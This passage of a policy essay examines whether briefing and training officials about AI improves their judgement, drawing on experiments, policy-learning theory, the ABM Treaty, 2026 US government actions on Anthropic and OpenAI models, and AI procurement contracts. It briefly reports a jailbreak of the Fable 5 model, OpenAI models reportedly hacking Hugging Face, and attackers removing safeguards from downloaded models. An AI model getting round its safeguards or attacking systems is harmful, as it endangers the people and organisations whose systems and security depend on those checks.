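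Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found a similar weakness among 400 people recruited mostly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21 percent were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants estimated the effect of a school programme, saw made-up results that were better or worse than they expected, and then estimated the effect again. They paid too little attention to margins of error, and the range in which they placed the true effect was 31 percent narrower than the evidence justified. Policymakers were also more confident than researchers at the start, despite knowing less about the programmes.

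Participants changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news. Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias among the Brazilian officials and found none on average, although their estimates were imprecise. If security officials have this bias, a supplier's successful demonstration would raise their opinion of a system more than a failed one would lower it.

The neglect of sample size is easier to fix. An acquisition officer who reads that some software is 95 percent accurate may trust the figure almost as much when it comes from 40 test runs as when it comes from 4,000. Vivalt and Coville found that people took better account of precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. So a course could teach officials to ask how many tests were run, which is much easier to remember than how to read a confidence interval.

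### Teaching officials to weigh evidence

Unlike the mayors' session, which was about a single policy, a training programme in Pakistan taught the general skill of judging whether evidence shows that one thing causes another. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) studied about 200 "deputy ministers", their term for new senior civil servants who had passed a highly competitive exam. A lottery gave each either a textbook on cause and effect or a self-help book. They wrote two essays about their book, watched a lecture by one of its authors and discussed it in a workshop. The work counted towards their graduation from the training academy, and the best essays won prizes.

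Later, the officials had to choose between deworming children in a town's schools and giving the schools computer labs. Mehmood and colleagues recommended the computers, so that nobody would choose deworming just to please them. They then showed everyone the results of a 20-year trial in which deworming had raised adult hourly earnings by 13 percent. Among the officials who had studied cause and effect, the share choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 percent. There was no similar shift in the self-help group. The trained officials also scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in the academy's regular exams on research methods and public policy, which the researchers hadn't arranged.

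The effect is far larger than the one in Brazil, but the choice was an exercise, and no school got a deworming programme because of it. People can follow the evidence much more easily when they have no budget to defend and nobody to disappoint.

The Brazilian officials responded to evidence without any such training, while the untrained Pakistani officials didn't. One possible reason is that the mayors at the tax session had chosen to come, whereas the Pakistani workshop was compulsory. If so, the AI curriculum that the White House ordered for defence and intelligence staff may be closer to the Pakistani workshop, and giving staff facts about AI may achieve little unless they also learn how to judge those facts.

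### When officials already have a view

Politicians often interpret evidence to fit opinions they already hold, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians performance figures for two suppliers of a public service and asked which supplier was doing better. Only one answer was correct, but the politicians relied heavily on their existing attitudes. Giving them more evidence made them rely on those attitudes even more, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

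Requiring politicians to give written reasons for their decisions about AI may not improve those decisions either, since a clever politician can always produce reasons. Christensen and Moynihan (2024), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, found that politicians who had to justify their evaluations relied more on their prior attitudes and less on the information in front of them. Politicians also resisted attempts to correct their biases more than members of the public did.

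These results seem to conflict with those from Brazil, where Hjort and colleagues found no confirmation bias on average. The subject probably explains much of the difference. Hardly anyone has strong feelings about tax reminders, but people have argued for decades about who should run public services. Some AI questions are like tax reminders, such as whether a classifier still works in snow. That isn't a partisan question, and an official can learn the answer without giving up anything. Whether to slow AI development or negotiate limits with China is more like the argument over public services, especially for an official who has publicly promised to win an AI race.

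The first kind of question could turn into the second. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) note in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early AI policymaking in the United States seemed bipartisan, and ask whether it will stay that way. If it doesn't, legislators may become harder to inform each year, which is a reason to brief them before they take sides. Career staff may be easier to teach than politicians. Friedman's two-minute lesson worked about equally well on military and civilian officials, but it was tested with a general knowledge survey, in which nobody has a political stake.

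### Trials of teaching about AI

A few researchers have run trials on informing officials about AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, an experiment they report in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). Some emails told a story about AI, some offered expert information, and the rest only described the think tank. Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. Engagement meant clicking a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar. The increases are relative, so if 3 percent of offices had responded to the plain email, about 4 percent would have responded to a story.

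One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. In a later article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) suggest that stories help legislators get up to speed quickly. Clicks can't show that, because someone can click on a link and learn nothing. But the trial does show that a story gets a legislator's attention about as well as a fact sheet does. That is useful for reaching officials but slightly worrying for their understanding, since the most gripping story about AI is often atypical. Well-resourced legislatures responded more, so emails like these may miss many of the legislators who have the least help. More encouragingly, offices in states that hadn't yet passed any AI laws also responded more.

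The trial closest to an AI course for officials is *AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024), which randomly assigned elite civil servants in Pakistan to workshops about AI. The workshops made them more willing to adopt AI and affected how much money they put towards digitisation. Citizens using an online platform also rated the efforts of trained officials more highly, particularly on land disputes. But the researchers also randomly exposed some officials to what they call AI fairness activism, which lowered their willingness to adopt AI, their funding for digitisation and their ratings. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer had registered a similar plan in 2021, *Training Policymakers in AI*, in which one group of deputy ministers would learn about the benefits of AI, another about its dangers, and a third would get no training.

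Teaching officials about AI can therefore change their attitudes and even their budgets, but the direction of the effect depended on what the teachers emphasised. Neither change shows that officials' judgement improved, because spending more on digitisation can be wise or wasteful. Similarly, a security course that made officials keener on AI, or more afraid of it, would not necessarily have improved their judgement. Such a course should be assessed by whether officials become better at telling which systems deserve approval.

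Training can also get people to use a particular tool. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to different combinations of training and access to an AI assistant built for their courts. Judges who got the assistant along with training tailored to it were more likely to adopt it. Knowing when to distrust a tool is a separate skill, which experiments on how people rely on AI advice test more directly.

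Most programmes report how many people they reached instead of running trials. According to Kaleem (2026), Pakistan's technology ministry plans to train 10,000 officials in AI. ControlAI counts the lawmakers it has briefed and those who then take its side. Even accurate counts like these are little help in judging what the teaching changed. If the organisers in Brazil had phoned only the mayors who attended, they would have found roughly 42 percent of them using reminder letters and could have claimed them all as successes, although about three quarters of those mayors would have been using the letters anyway. ControlAI's list of supporters probably also includes some lawmakers who would have taken its side without a briefing, but nobody can say how many without a comparison group.

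### Forgetting and changing jobs

A lesson helps only if its effect lasts until the official needs it. The trials differ a lot in how long researchers waited before measuring that effect.

| Trial | What researchers measured | Time since the last lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Accuracy of survey answers | Minutes |
| Vivalt and Coville | Beliefs about school programmes | Minutes |
| Mehmood and colleagues, on cause and effect | Choice of policy in an exercise | About 2 months |
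| Hjort and colleagues | Use of tax reminders | 15 to 24 months |

The Pakistani researchers describe their effects as lasting six months, counting from when the officials got their books, but the deworming exercise in May 2021 came only about two months after the workshop. Friedman surveyed each official only once, so the effect of the two-minute lesson may have worn off by the following week. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, offers some hope because it found that certain kinds of training durably improved people's forecasts. But its forecasters got regular practice by continuing to make predictions, while an acquisition officer may go a year without seeing an AI contract.

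The trial in Brazil provides the best evidence that a lesson can last, since mayors' beliefs were still more accurate up to two years later. But their four-year terms began shortly after the convention, so most of them were presumably still in office when the callers phoned. The trial therefore didn't test what happens when a new mayor takes office.

Turnover could easily matter more than forgetting. Suppose a third of the officials who take a course leave their posts each year. After three years about 30 percent remain, and if half of those have forgotten what they learned, the course can influence about 15 percent of the decisions it was meant for. Some of those who left will have taken their knowledge to more important jobs. Colleagues can also learn some of the material. In Brazil, tax officials' beliefs became more accurate even though the mayors had attended, and Hjort and colleagues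 think the printed summary may have helped. Written guidance is less engaging than a live demonstration, but it remains in the office when people leave.

Officials can also be misled by what they remember. A 2024 briefing on what AI can do in cyberattacks, for example, is now badly out of date. Lessons on how to question a test result should stay useful for longer than lessons on what the latest models can do.

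### From tax letters to decisions about AI

Overconfidence is the finding most likely to apply to AI. Friedman found it in all nineteen groups of officials and on nearly every subject, whether they answered in numbers or in words, and it looked even worse for predictions than for facts, so it would be surprising if AI were an exception. Overconfidence about AI may be harder to correct, because people become better calibrated by finding out when they were wrong, and nobody can give an official that feedback on the chance of losing control of an AI system. Officials could still practise on questions that resolve quickly, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by March, but being good at those may not make someone good at judging the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

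The Brazilian result applies to only some decisions about AI. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, mayors already wanted more tax revenue, and a mayor has a lot of power to adopt such a policy. Adding a line to a standard contract that makes suppliers report how many tests they ran is a similar decision, but delaying a weapon that a superior wants this year is very different. The presenter in Brazil could also cite several trials that had measured the letters' effects, whereas someone explaining loss of control has to rely on arguments, laboratory tests and a few incidents, which leave officials much more room to keep their existing beliefs.

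Secrecy adds another difficulty. A mayor could hand the summary to the tax office, but an official who learns about a flaw in a classified system may not be allowed to tell colleagues. Outside researchers also can't ask a defence ministry two years later what it did, so a failing programme could continue for a long time without anyone noticing. High stakes give an official who might start a war good reason to think carefully, but that official may also have only ten minutes to decide and a superior who has already made up their mind.

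A short course could plausibly get acquisition officers to ask for test data, because asking is easy and doesn't require them to reverse a position. There is much less reason to think it would get ministers to abandon programmes they have publicly defended. If ministers are like the Danish politicians, a longer briefing might even make them defend those programmes harder.

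## From better judgement to different policy

A course can improve an official's judgement without changing government policy. Policy changes when someone with authority acts. Most people who take courses have little authority, but they can influence the people who have it in several ways.

Suppose a mid-level official at a cyber agency learns that the newest models find flaws in software faster than suppliers can repair them. The official could put the subject on the agenda for the agency's weekly meeting, where it would compete for time with a ransomware case and a budget cut. If the director asks what to do, the official could suggest a workable option, such as giving hospitals' security teams early access to new models. If another department proposes closing the team that tests models, the official could block the plan or delay it until its sponsor moves on. Someone more senior could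 move money or staff, for example by reassigning six engineers from an old project. A director who realises that the agency can't do the job well could delegate it to an agency that can.

These actions require different amounts of knowledge. An official who is merely aware of a subject can raise it at a meeting, but drafting a workable option requires some knowledge of both the technology and the law. Delegating mostly requires knowing who is competent. Teaching officials this is a modest task, and it may be more useful than another hour on how developers train models.

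### What officials do with research

*The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) describes seven ways of thinking about the use of research, which later writers usually reduce to three. In instrumental use, a finding directly informs a decision, as when the Brazilian mayors heard about tax letters and then sent them. In conceptual use, research changes how officials think about a subject without settling any particular decision. In symbolic use, officials cite research to support a position they already held, or commission a study to put off acting.

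Weiss thought that officials mostly use research conceptually. In a 1977 article, Weiss wrote that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems."

If that is also true of AI briefings, an evaluator who looks for decisions that officials trace to a briefing will miss most of the effect. A legislator might vote for a testing requirement in 2028 because of an idea from a 2026 briefing they have since forgotten. But people running any programme with no visible results can also use conceptual influence as an excuse. Weiss also warned that the ideas that reach government this way include wrong and outdated ones, because nobody checks them first.

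### When experts agree about causes

Peter Haas argues in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992) that leaders depend most on experts when they face a problem they don't understand. He defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging whether a claim is true, and a policy project. Uncertain leaders turn to the network to learn what each option would lead to, and sometimes what their own interests are. Members of the network then take government jobs and make their shared beliefs part of routine policy.

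The theory suggests that experts have more influence when they agree. A minister who hears five incompatible accounts of a danger can pick the most convenient one. Specialists in AI risk don't yet form a single community of this kind. The experts in Field's survey disagreed about whether people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, and the practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey gave very different odds of losing control. Cryptographers, who design and attack codes, come much closer to Haas's description because they largely agree on what counts as breaking a code and can check each other's attacks.

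Haas's theory has a weakness for predicting what will happen, though. It's easy to find a network of experts behind almost any policy after the fact, but much harder to find the networks leaders ignored, even though their members agreed just as firmly.

### Why a government may not learn what its officials know

Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had worked on nuclear policy in the State Department, distinguished two kinds of learning in *Nuclear Learning and U.S.-Soviet Security Regimes* (1987). In simple learning, leaders find better means to the goals they already have. In complex learning, they notice that their goals conflict, and they change their priorities. A government that wants to win an AI race would show simple learning if it added a safety test to its programme, and complex learning if it decided that winning a race to build something uncontrollable isn't worth much. Nye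 also pointed out that individual officials can learn while the state doesn't, because the distribution of power determines whose learning matters.

Jack Levy's *Learning and Foreign Policy* (1994) describes the steps between a change in judgement and a change in policy. Organisations learn only through the people in them. Somebody draws a lesson from experience and gains enough influence to write it into a procedure, which then changes what the organisation does. The process can stall at any step, which is one possible reason for the gap between judgement and action in the practitioner survey.

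Levy also pointed out that people can learn the wrong lesson, and that policy can change without anybody learning anything, for instance when a new appointee arrives with different opinions. So if a ministry changes its policy a month after a briefing, an evaluator needs to find out whether the same people are in charge and whether their beliefs changed.

In the American examples, the process often stalls when officials would risk "getting ahead of the president." According to Sanger and Volz, former officials said that some people in the Trump administration wanted to do more about AI safety but didn't want to cross him. Michael Garcia, who helped run policy at the federal cybersecurity agency until June 2026, said technology executives would call the president when they heard about a possible new policy, and the policy would then be changed or dropped. If Garcia is right, better-informed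 staff would mostly have improved drafts of policies that were never issued.

### Windows of opportunity

John Kingdon studied why governments suddenly take up some subjects they have ignored for years. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he conducted 247 interviews in Washington with people who worked on health and transport. He described three largely separate streams: people notice problems, specialists work on solutions, and politics changes through elections, public mood and lobbying. A policy has its best chance when the three meet, often because of a crisis or a new administration. Kingdon called these moments policy windows, and they usually close quickly.

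Specialists often promote a proposal for years, then present it as the solution to whatever crisis arises. The proposals that survive tend to be technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to the people who vote on them. Kingdon also found that presidents and other prominent figures have the most influence over the agenda, while civil servants, staff and academics have more influence over which policy options are considered.

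Officials need to take AI courses before a crisis, because they won't have time during one. An official who learned about model testing the year before can draft a testing rule in a week when the opportunity arises. If nobody has learned about it in advance, leaders will probably use whatever legal power is most readily available, even if it fits the problem badly.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

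*The Emergence of Cooperation* (Adler, 1992) makes the best-known case that experts' ideas changed policy on a catastrophic risk. It argues that a group of American thinkers developed the idea of nuclear arms control, persuaded their own government and then spread the idea to the Soviet Union, and that this led to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

The group's central idea was that two nuclear powers are safest when each could still retaliate after being hit, because neither then gains from striking first. Strategists such as Thomas Schelling had reached this conclusion by about 1960. On this view, defending cities against missiles is dangerous. A country with good defences might attack first, expecting to stop the few missiles its rival could still launch. The rival would fear this and build more missiles, or fire early in a crisis. Most people would assume that missile defences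 make a country safer, so leaders were unlikely to conclude the opposite unless somebody explained it to them.

Members of the group got into government, much as Haas's theory would predict. Jerome Wiesner became President Kennedy's science adviser, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, came to share the argument against large missile defences. American scientists also made the same argument to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear dangers. In 1967 McNamara made the case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who objected that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited each country to two defended sites, with at most 100 interceptors per site.

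Adler emphasises that nobody had experience of a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers, so leaders' expectations depended on the experts' theories and models. Officials who think about losing control of AI are in a similar position.

But both governments also had ordinary strategic reasons to sign. Missile defences were expensive, and an attacker could overwhelm them with extra warheads and decoys for less money. The Soviets worried about American technology, while the Americans wanted to slow the Soviet missile build-up. President Nixon also faced opposition at home, where a Senate amendment to stop his missile defence system failed on a tied vote in 1969. In *The Double Game* (2018), the historian James Cameron argues from records of private conversations that Nixon never believed in the theory of stability and gave up missile defence largely because of domestic opposition. Cameron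 also writes that the 1972 agreements fitted Schelling's vision well. If both are true, a leader can sign a policy that closely matches experts' advice without ever accepting their reasons.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) offers a compromise between these explanations. People who blame war on groups with an interest in weapons want disarmament, those who think certain weapons make war more likely want stability, and those who blame hostile states want an advantage over them. It argues that the ABM Treaty succeeded because its creators and supporters served all three purposes. Nixon could therefore support the treaty without agreeing with Schelling.

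The weapons that the treaty didn't limit help to show how far the experts' influence depended on governments' interests. Many arms control experts also opposed putting several independently aimed warheads on one missile, because such missiles reward whoever fires first. They had opposed missile defences for much the same reason. But the United States was ahead in this technology, and the 1972 agreements didn't limit it. Henry Kissinger, who had led the negotiations as Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. The same experts, making similar arguments, prevailed on missile defences, where their advice suited both governments, but not on multiple warheads, where it would have required the United States to give up its lead.

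The experts' ideas probably determined what kind of agreement the two countries made, while interests determined when they made it and what they left out. Cost alone could have led each government to cancel its own defences without a treaty, but without the experts' theory, it's hard to see why anyone would have proposed a ban on defending cities. This account gives expertise a smaller role than Adler does.

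Officials also learned by negotiating, which showed them what the other side would accept in a way that lectures could not. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, examines three cases from the early Cold War in which officials on both sides learned to cooperate by experimenting. Between 1964 and 1966, for example, they worked out an agreement that kept West Germany from having its own nuclear weapons, which opened the way to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

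The ABM case took about twelve years from the theory to the treaty, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. Advocates of AI courses can take some encouragement from this, but twelve years would be too long if human-level AI arrives by 2032.

### Mythos and the June restrictions

In 2026, the American government responded within months to a new AI model, Anthropic's Mythos. The company had kept an early version from the public in April because of its hacking ability. According to the Los Angeles Times' *It's going to be fine*, Anthropic told the administration about the model, and in June Trump ordered a framework for government oversight of the release of the most advanced models. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the model had "spooked the federal government", which worried about its own systems as well as wider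 security.

The framework was voluntary. Companies could submit new models for a 30-day safety review, as Sanger and Volz describe, but open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, were exempt. The administration has kept the framework's details classified, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the reviews are.

The timing makes Mythos the most likely cause. Trump had revoked the previous administration's order on AI oversight on returning to office and, as The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) notes, took more than 16 months to issue a fuller order of his own. But the briefings don't deserve all the credit, because Anthropic's decision in April was public and officials would have read about the model in the newspapers anyway. Private briefings may have made the danger clearer or brought the order forward by a few weeks,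 but nobody has published evidence of either.

The exemption for open-source models is also puzzling. An attacker can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so an official who understood the risk would have wanted to cover such models too. The people who drafted the order may not have known this, but it's at least as likely that they knew and lost the argument, or saw no practical way to make a voluntary review apply to models from Chinese companies.

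A much harsher measure followed on 12 June, when Anthropic received an export control directive that barred every foreign national from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

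The directive didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had heard of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. The company looked at a demonstration and said the technique had turned up a few minor flaws, all already known. Other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

If Anthropic was right, somebody in government misread a demonstration because they saw a model do something forbidden and didn't ask whether it was doing anything new. A half-day course could teach officials to ask that question. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak sound trivial, and the government may have had intelligence that it couldn't put in a letter.

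Some officials must have known Fable 5 well. Anthropic says the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups spent thousands of hours in total testing its safeguards in the weeks before launch. It is unknown whether the people who wrote the directive consulted the testers. If they didn't, this would be a clear example of Levy's problem, in which one office makes a decision without the knowledge held in another.

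Kingdon's account explains the choice of legal tool better than the danger does. A jailbreak is just as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, so a rule about nationality is an odd response. But export controls were already law and could take effect immediately. The administration and Anthropic were also on bad terms. The Korea Times reports that the Pentagon had tried to label the company's models a security risk, and Trump later boasted that he had stopped Anthropic from doing bad things. A political motive is therefore possible, although the directive alone can't prove one.

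The government then reversed itself in two steps. By 27 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had let Anthropic restore trusted cyber defenders' access to Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Access to both models would return on 1 July, 19 days after the directive, according to *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026).

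The government returned the model to defenders first. A well-informed official might have chosen this because it helps people who repair flaws before it helps those who exploit them, but it was also the least embarrassing way to start reversing the order. The public record doesn't show why the government changed its mind. Anthropic may have fixed something, or officials may have decided that the jailbreak was minor. Customers may also have complained. Public opinion is the least likely explanation for the original order, since there had been no public campaign against Fable 5.

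### What Trump said and what his government did

By September, more people were warning about AI. OpenAI models had hacked the company Hugging Face in July, and more than 1,300 AI company employees had signed a letter asking for international safeguards. Then Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning that was viewed over 150 million times, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Trump told a reporter that it was "going to be fine". On 14 September he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres which pleased only China.

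Even an incident like this one may not automatically produce understanding. An industry source told the Los Angeles Times that it wasn't clear Trump understood the technology, though the source couldn't know what he was thinking and may have wanted him to act. The same source named the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Office of the National Cyber Director as the most worried people in an administration that mostly wanted to speed up. This illustrates Nye's point about power, since Bessent's concern could shape policy only as far as Trump allowed.

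Trump's post left room for the government to sometimes restrain AI companies. *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, in The Straits Times, reports that he also claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them and promised to keep using it. His government had already pulled two models off the market that summer. Someone who judged American policy only by the president's posts would have missed the government's most forceful actions.

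Two weeks later, Trump signed an accord with leaders of six AI companies. They promised internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump called this "self-policing". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On 4 October, Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities. It was called the Super Intelligence Force, after the administration's new name for AI.

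Asking a task force for a report can be a way to learn about a subject or, in Weiss's terms, a symbolic way to put it off. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found no stated power to enforce the accord. Two weeks after the announcement, Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026) described a group trying to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, which is more than symbolic if it works.

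Trump sounded milder in November, when he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as the United States didn't come second to China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). But ten days later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

Public opinion seems a plausible reason for Trump's milder tone, though the timing doesn't fit well. AI had become a liability for his party before the midterm elections on 3 November, yet he was most dismissive before the vote and softened afterwards. Voters were also as worried about data centres, jobs and their children's education as about catastrophe, so a president who was simply following them might have dealt with those concerns first.

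Tech executives lobbied on both sides. Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk wanted more caution, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia blamed the fear on the cybersecurity industry. David Sacks, who had dismissed Coxon's warning as an operation to scare the public, had left his post as AI adviser, and Clayton was expected to replace him. Trump may have softened because he was hearing from different people, even if his beliefs about AI hadn't changed.

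Trump's stated priority in both months was to stay ahead of China, so his softer tone is weak evidence that he understood AI better. At most it looks like simple learning, in which he became willing to use different means to the same end. A new adviser and the elections both seem better explanations than a briefing that changed his mind, though nobody outside the White House knows what people told him.

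### The encryption weaknesses

The best recent example of expert understanding changing government behaviour happened mostly in secret. Encryption protects bank payments and private messages with mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve without a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has worked on such problems for decades.

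*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on 6 December, reports that the government and the leading AI companies had been holding private talks since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. One fear was that China might steal the results.

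The New York Times had reported the request three days earlier, with slightly different details. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA asked the two companies to stop and leave any further research to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. In this account, the request came only weeks before the Times report. The two accounts are compatible if the companies raised the subject in the summer and the NSA made its request in the autumn, but no official has published the dates.

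An agency can understand a problem very well and still explain it badly. The public learned about this one in a confusing week. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards. Independent cryptographers called the attack impractical. On 2 December, the NSA urged everyone to upgrade their encryption faster, citing "recent discoveries" by AI companies (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin plunged, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to work out how serious the danger was.

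On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that use different mathematics intended to withstand quantum computers. The companies had reported their findings to the government and consulted it about what to disclose.

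VandeHei says it's unclear whether all the companies paused. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop asking the company's models cryptography questions, but some of the work continued. Anthropic published its papers on the newer standards after the reported request, although it may have done the research before, and the joint statement describes those papers as unrelated to the weaknesses. Google's response isn't public.

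The joint statement makes full compliance look less likely. In it, the companies say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release and argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), a news agency report carried by Khaleej Times, described this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing. But if the NSA allowed a small team to carry on, a company could keep testing and still comply. Without the text of the request, it is unclear what compliance would have required.

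The reason for the request is easier to work out. It was probably officials' understanding of AI, the NSA's own interests, or both. Public opinion can't explain the request, because the public didn't know. Lobbying is a poor explanation, since the companies argued against slowing such research. There was also no incident of the usual kind, because no AI had broken widely used encryption, although Chen compared the danger with the flaws that AI had helped find in the PHP programming language in October.

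An NSA mathematician could see why faster progress on these problems mattered without taking a course. The agency also had working relationships with the companies and people who could check their claims. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. He also reports that it examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and occasionally delays them. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models, though it isn't entirely clear why it keeps this oversight secret.

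But the NSA also breaks codes. An agency that wanted to keep new attacks from China, or save them for its own use, would also have asked the companies to stop and to send their findings to a small team it supervised. The NSA then warned the public sooner than the companies expected and published instructions for upgrading. This is some evidence that it wasn't saving the attacks for itself, since an agency that wanted to go on reading other people's messages would have had good reason to delay. Most likely, the NSA's expertise allowed it to understand the findings, and its mission gave it a reason to act quickly.

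The government also had a solution ready, as Kingdon would have predicted. Replacement standards already existed because of the older worry about quantum computers. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes an executive order from June that told regulators to propose a deadline of 31 December 2030 for federal contractors to adopt them. When the AI findings arrived, the NSA could ask everyone to speed up a plan they already had. Nobody has an equivalent plan for an AI system that escapes human control, so an official who was just as alarmed about that would have much less to propose.

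The encryption episode is therefore good evidence for having a competent agency, and for companies telling it what they find. It is much weaker evidence for briefing officials in general, because the person who most needed to understand something outside their field was whoever approved the request, and they could rely on the NSA. The American president and his agencies can also act unusually fast without a new law, so the same knowledge might have taken much longer to change policy in a government that needed a parliamentary vote.

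Whether the pause made anyone safer depends on how soon somebody else finds the same weaknesses. If the companies slowed down, thieves had less to steal, but defenders may also have learned about further weaknesses later than they otherwise would have. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. If a hostile government needs two years to make the same discoveries, the two companies will have moved in time, but many federal contractors may not have, unless regulators bring the 2030 deadline forward.

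## Buying and testing AI systems

Few officials will have to decide what to do about something like the encryption weaknesses, but many more buy software or help test it, and a course could plausibly change how they do that. If they write what they learn into a contract, it can also stay useful after they change jobs.

### How a purchase works

A large government software purchase usually has six steps. Someone writes a requirement stating what the system is for. Suppliers compete for the work, and the winner signs a contract. Testers try out the system, an official approves it for use, and the supplier then sends updates for years.

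Writing the requirement is probably the most important step. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) cites a study of military aviation accidents in which 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affected safety were made while the concept was still being developed. An informed buyer can use this step to list the failures that would make the system unacceptable and to state a purpose narrow enough to test, which "helps analysts" is not.

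Buyers have the most bargaining power while suppliers are still competing for the contract. That is the time to ask for access for outside testers, because after signing, a supplier can charge for each new demand or refuse it. The contract can also limit what the system may do, require new tests after updates, and let the buyer stop using the system without paying a penalty. Testers can insist on testing the system under conditions like those of real use, and the approving official can allow one use for one year instead of every use indefinitely.

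AI differs most from older equipment in how it is updated. A tank that passed its tests in March is much the same in September, but a supplier may have replaced an AI model several times by then. Each new version can fail at something the old one did well, so the March results may be a poor guide to how the September model performs.

An official who takes a course on AI may control only part of the buying process. An older CNAS report on American defence buying describes three separate processes for deciding what the military needs, how much it will buy, and whom it will buy from. An acquisition officer may therefore receive a requirement that other people finished a year earlier.

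### A model for intelligence analysts

Suppose an intelligence agency receives 4,000 reports a day about a neighbouring country's missile forces. It wants a model that picks out the few that could signal an attack and summarises them for analysts. An attack could come as a surprise if the model misses a sign of it, and frightened leaders might strike first if the model makes a routine exercise look like an attack.

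| Step | An uninformed buyer asks | An informed buyer asks | Contract term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Will it save analysts time? | Which reports must it not miss, and how many false alarms can analysts check in a day? | Separate limits on misses and false alarms |
| Competition | Which model has the best benchmark scores? | How does each model do on old reports that no supplier has seen? | Every bidder takes the agency's secret test |
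| Contract | What does it cost per user? | Who may test it, and whom may they tell? | Outside testers get full access and may share results with other agencies |
| Testing | Did it pass? | How many important reports did the test include, and were any of them forgeries? | A minimum number of important reports, some of them deceptive |
| Approval | Is it ready? | Ready for what? | One year of sorting and summarising, with no automatic link to warning or targeting systems |
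| Updates | Will we always have the latest version? | What happens to our test results when you change the model? | Notice of every change, a retest before the switch, and 90 days' access to the old version |

The buyer also needs to ask who can switch the model off and how the analysts will do their jobs once it is off. The contract could let the duty officer suspend the model immediately. That right will be of little use if the analysts have forgotten how to sort reports themselves, so the agency might have them work without the model one day a month.

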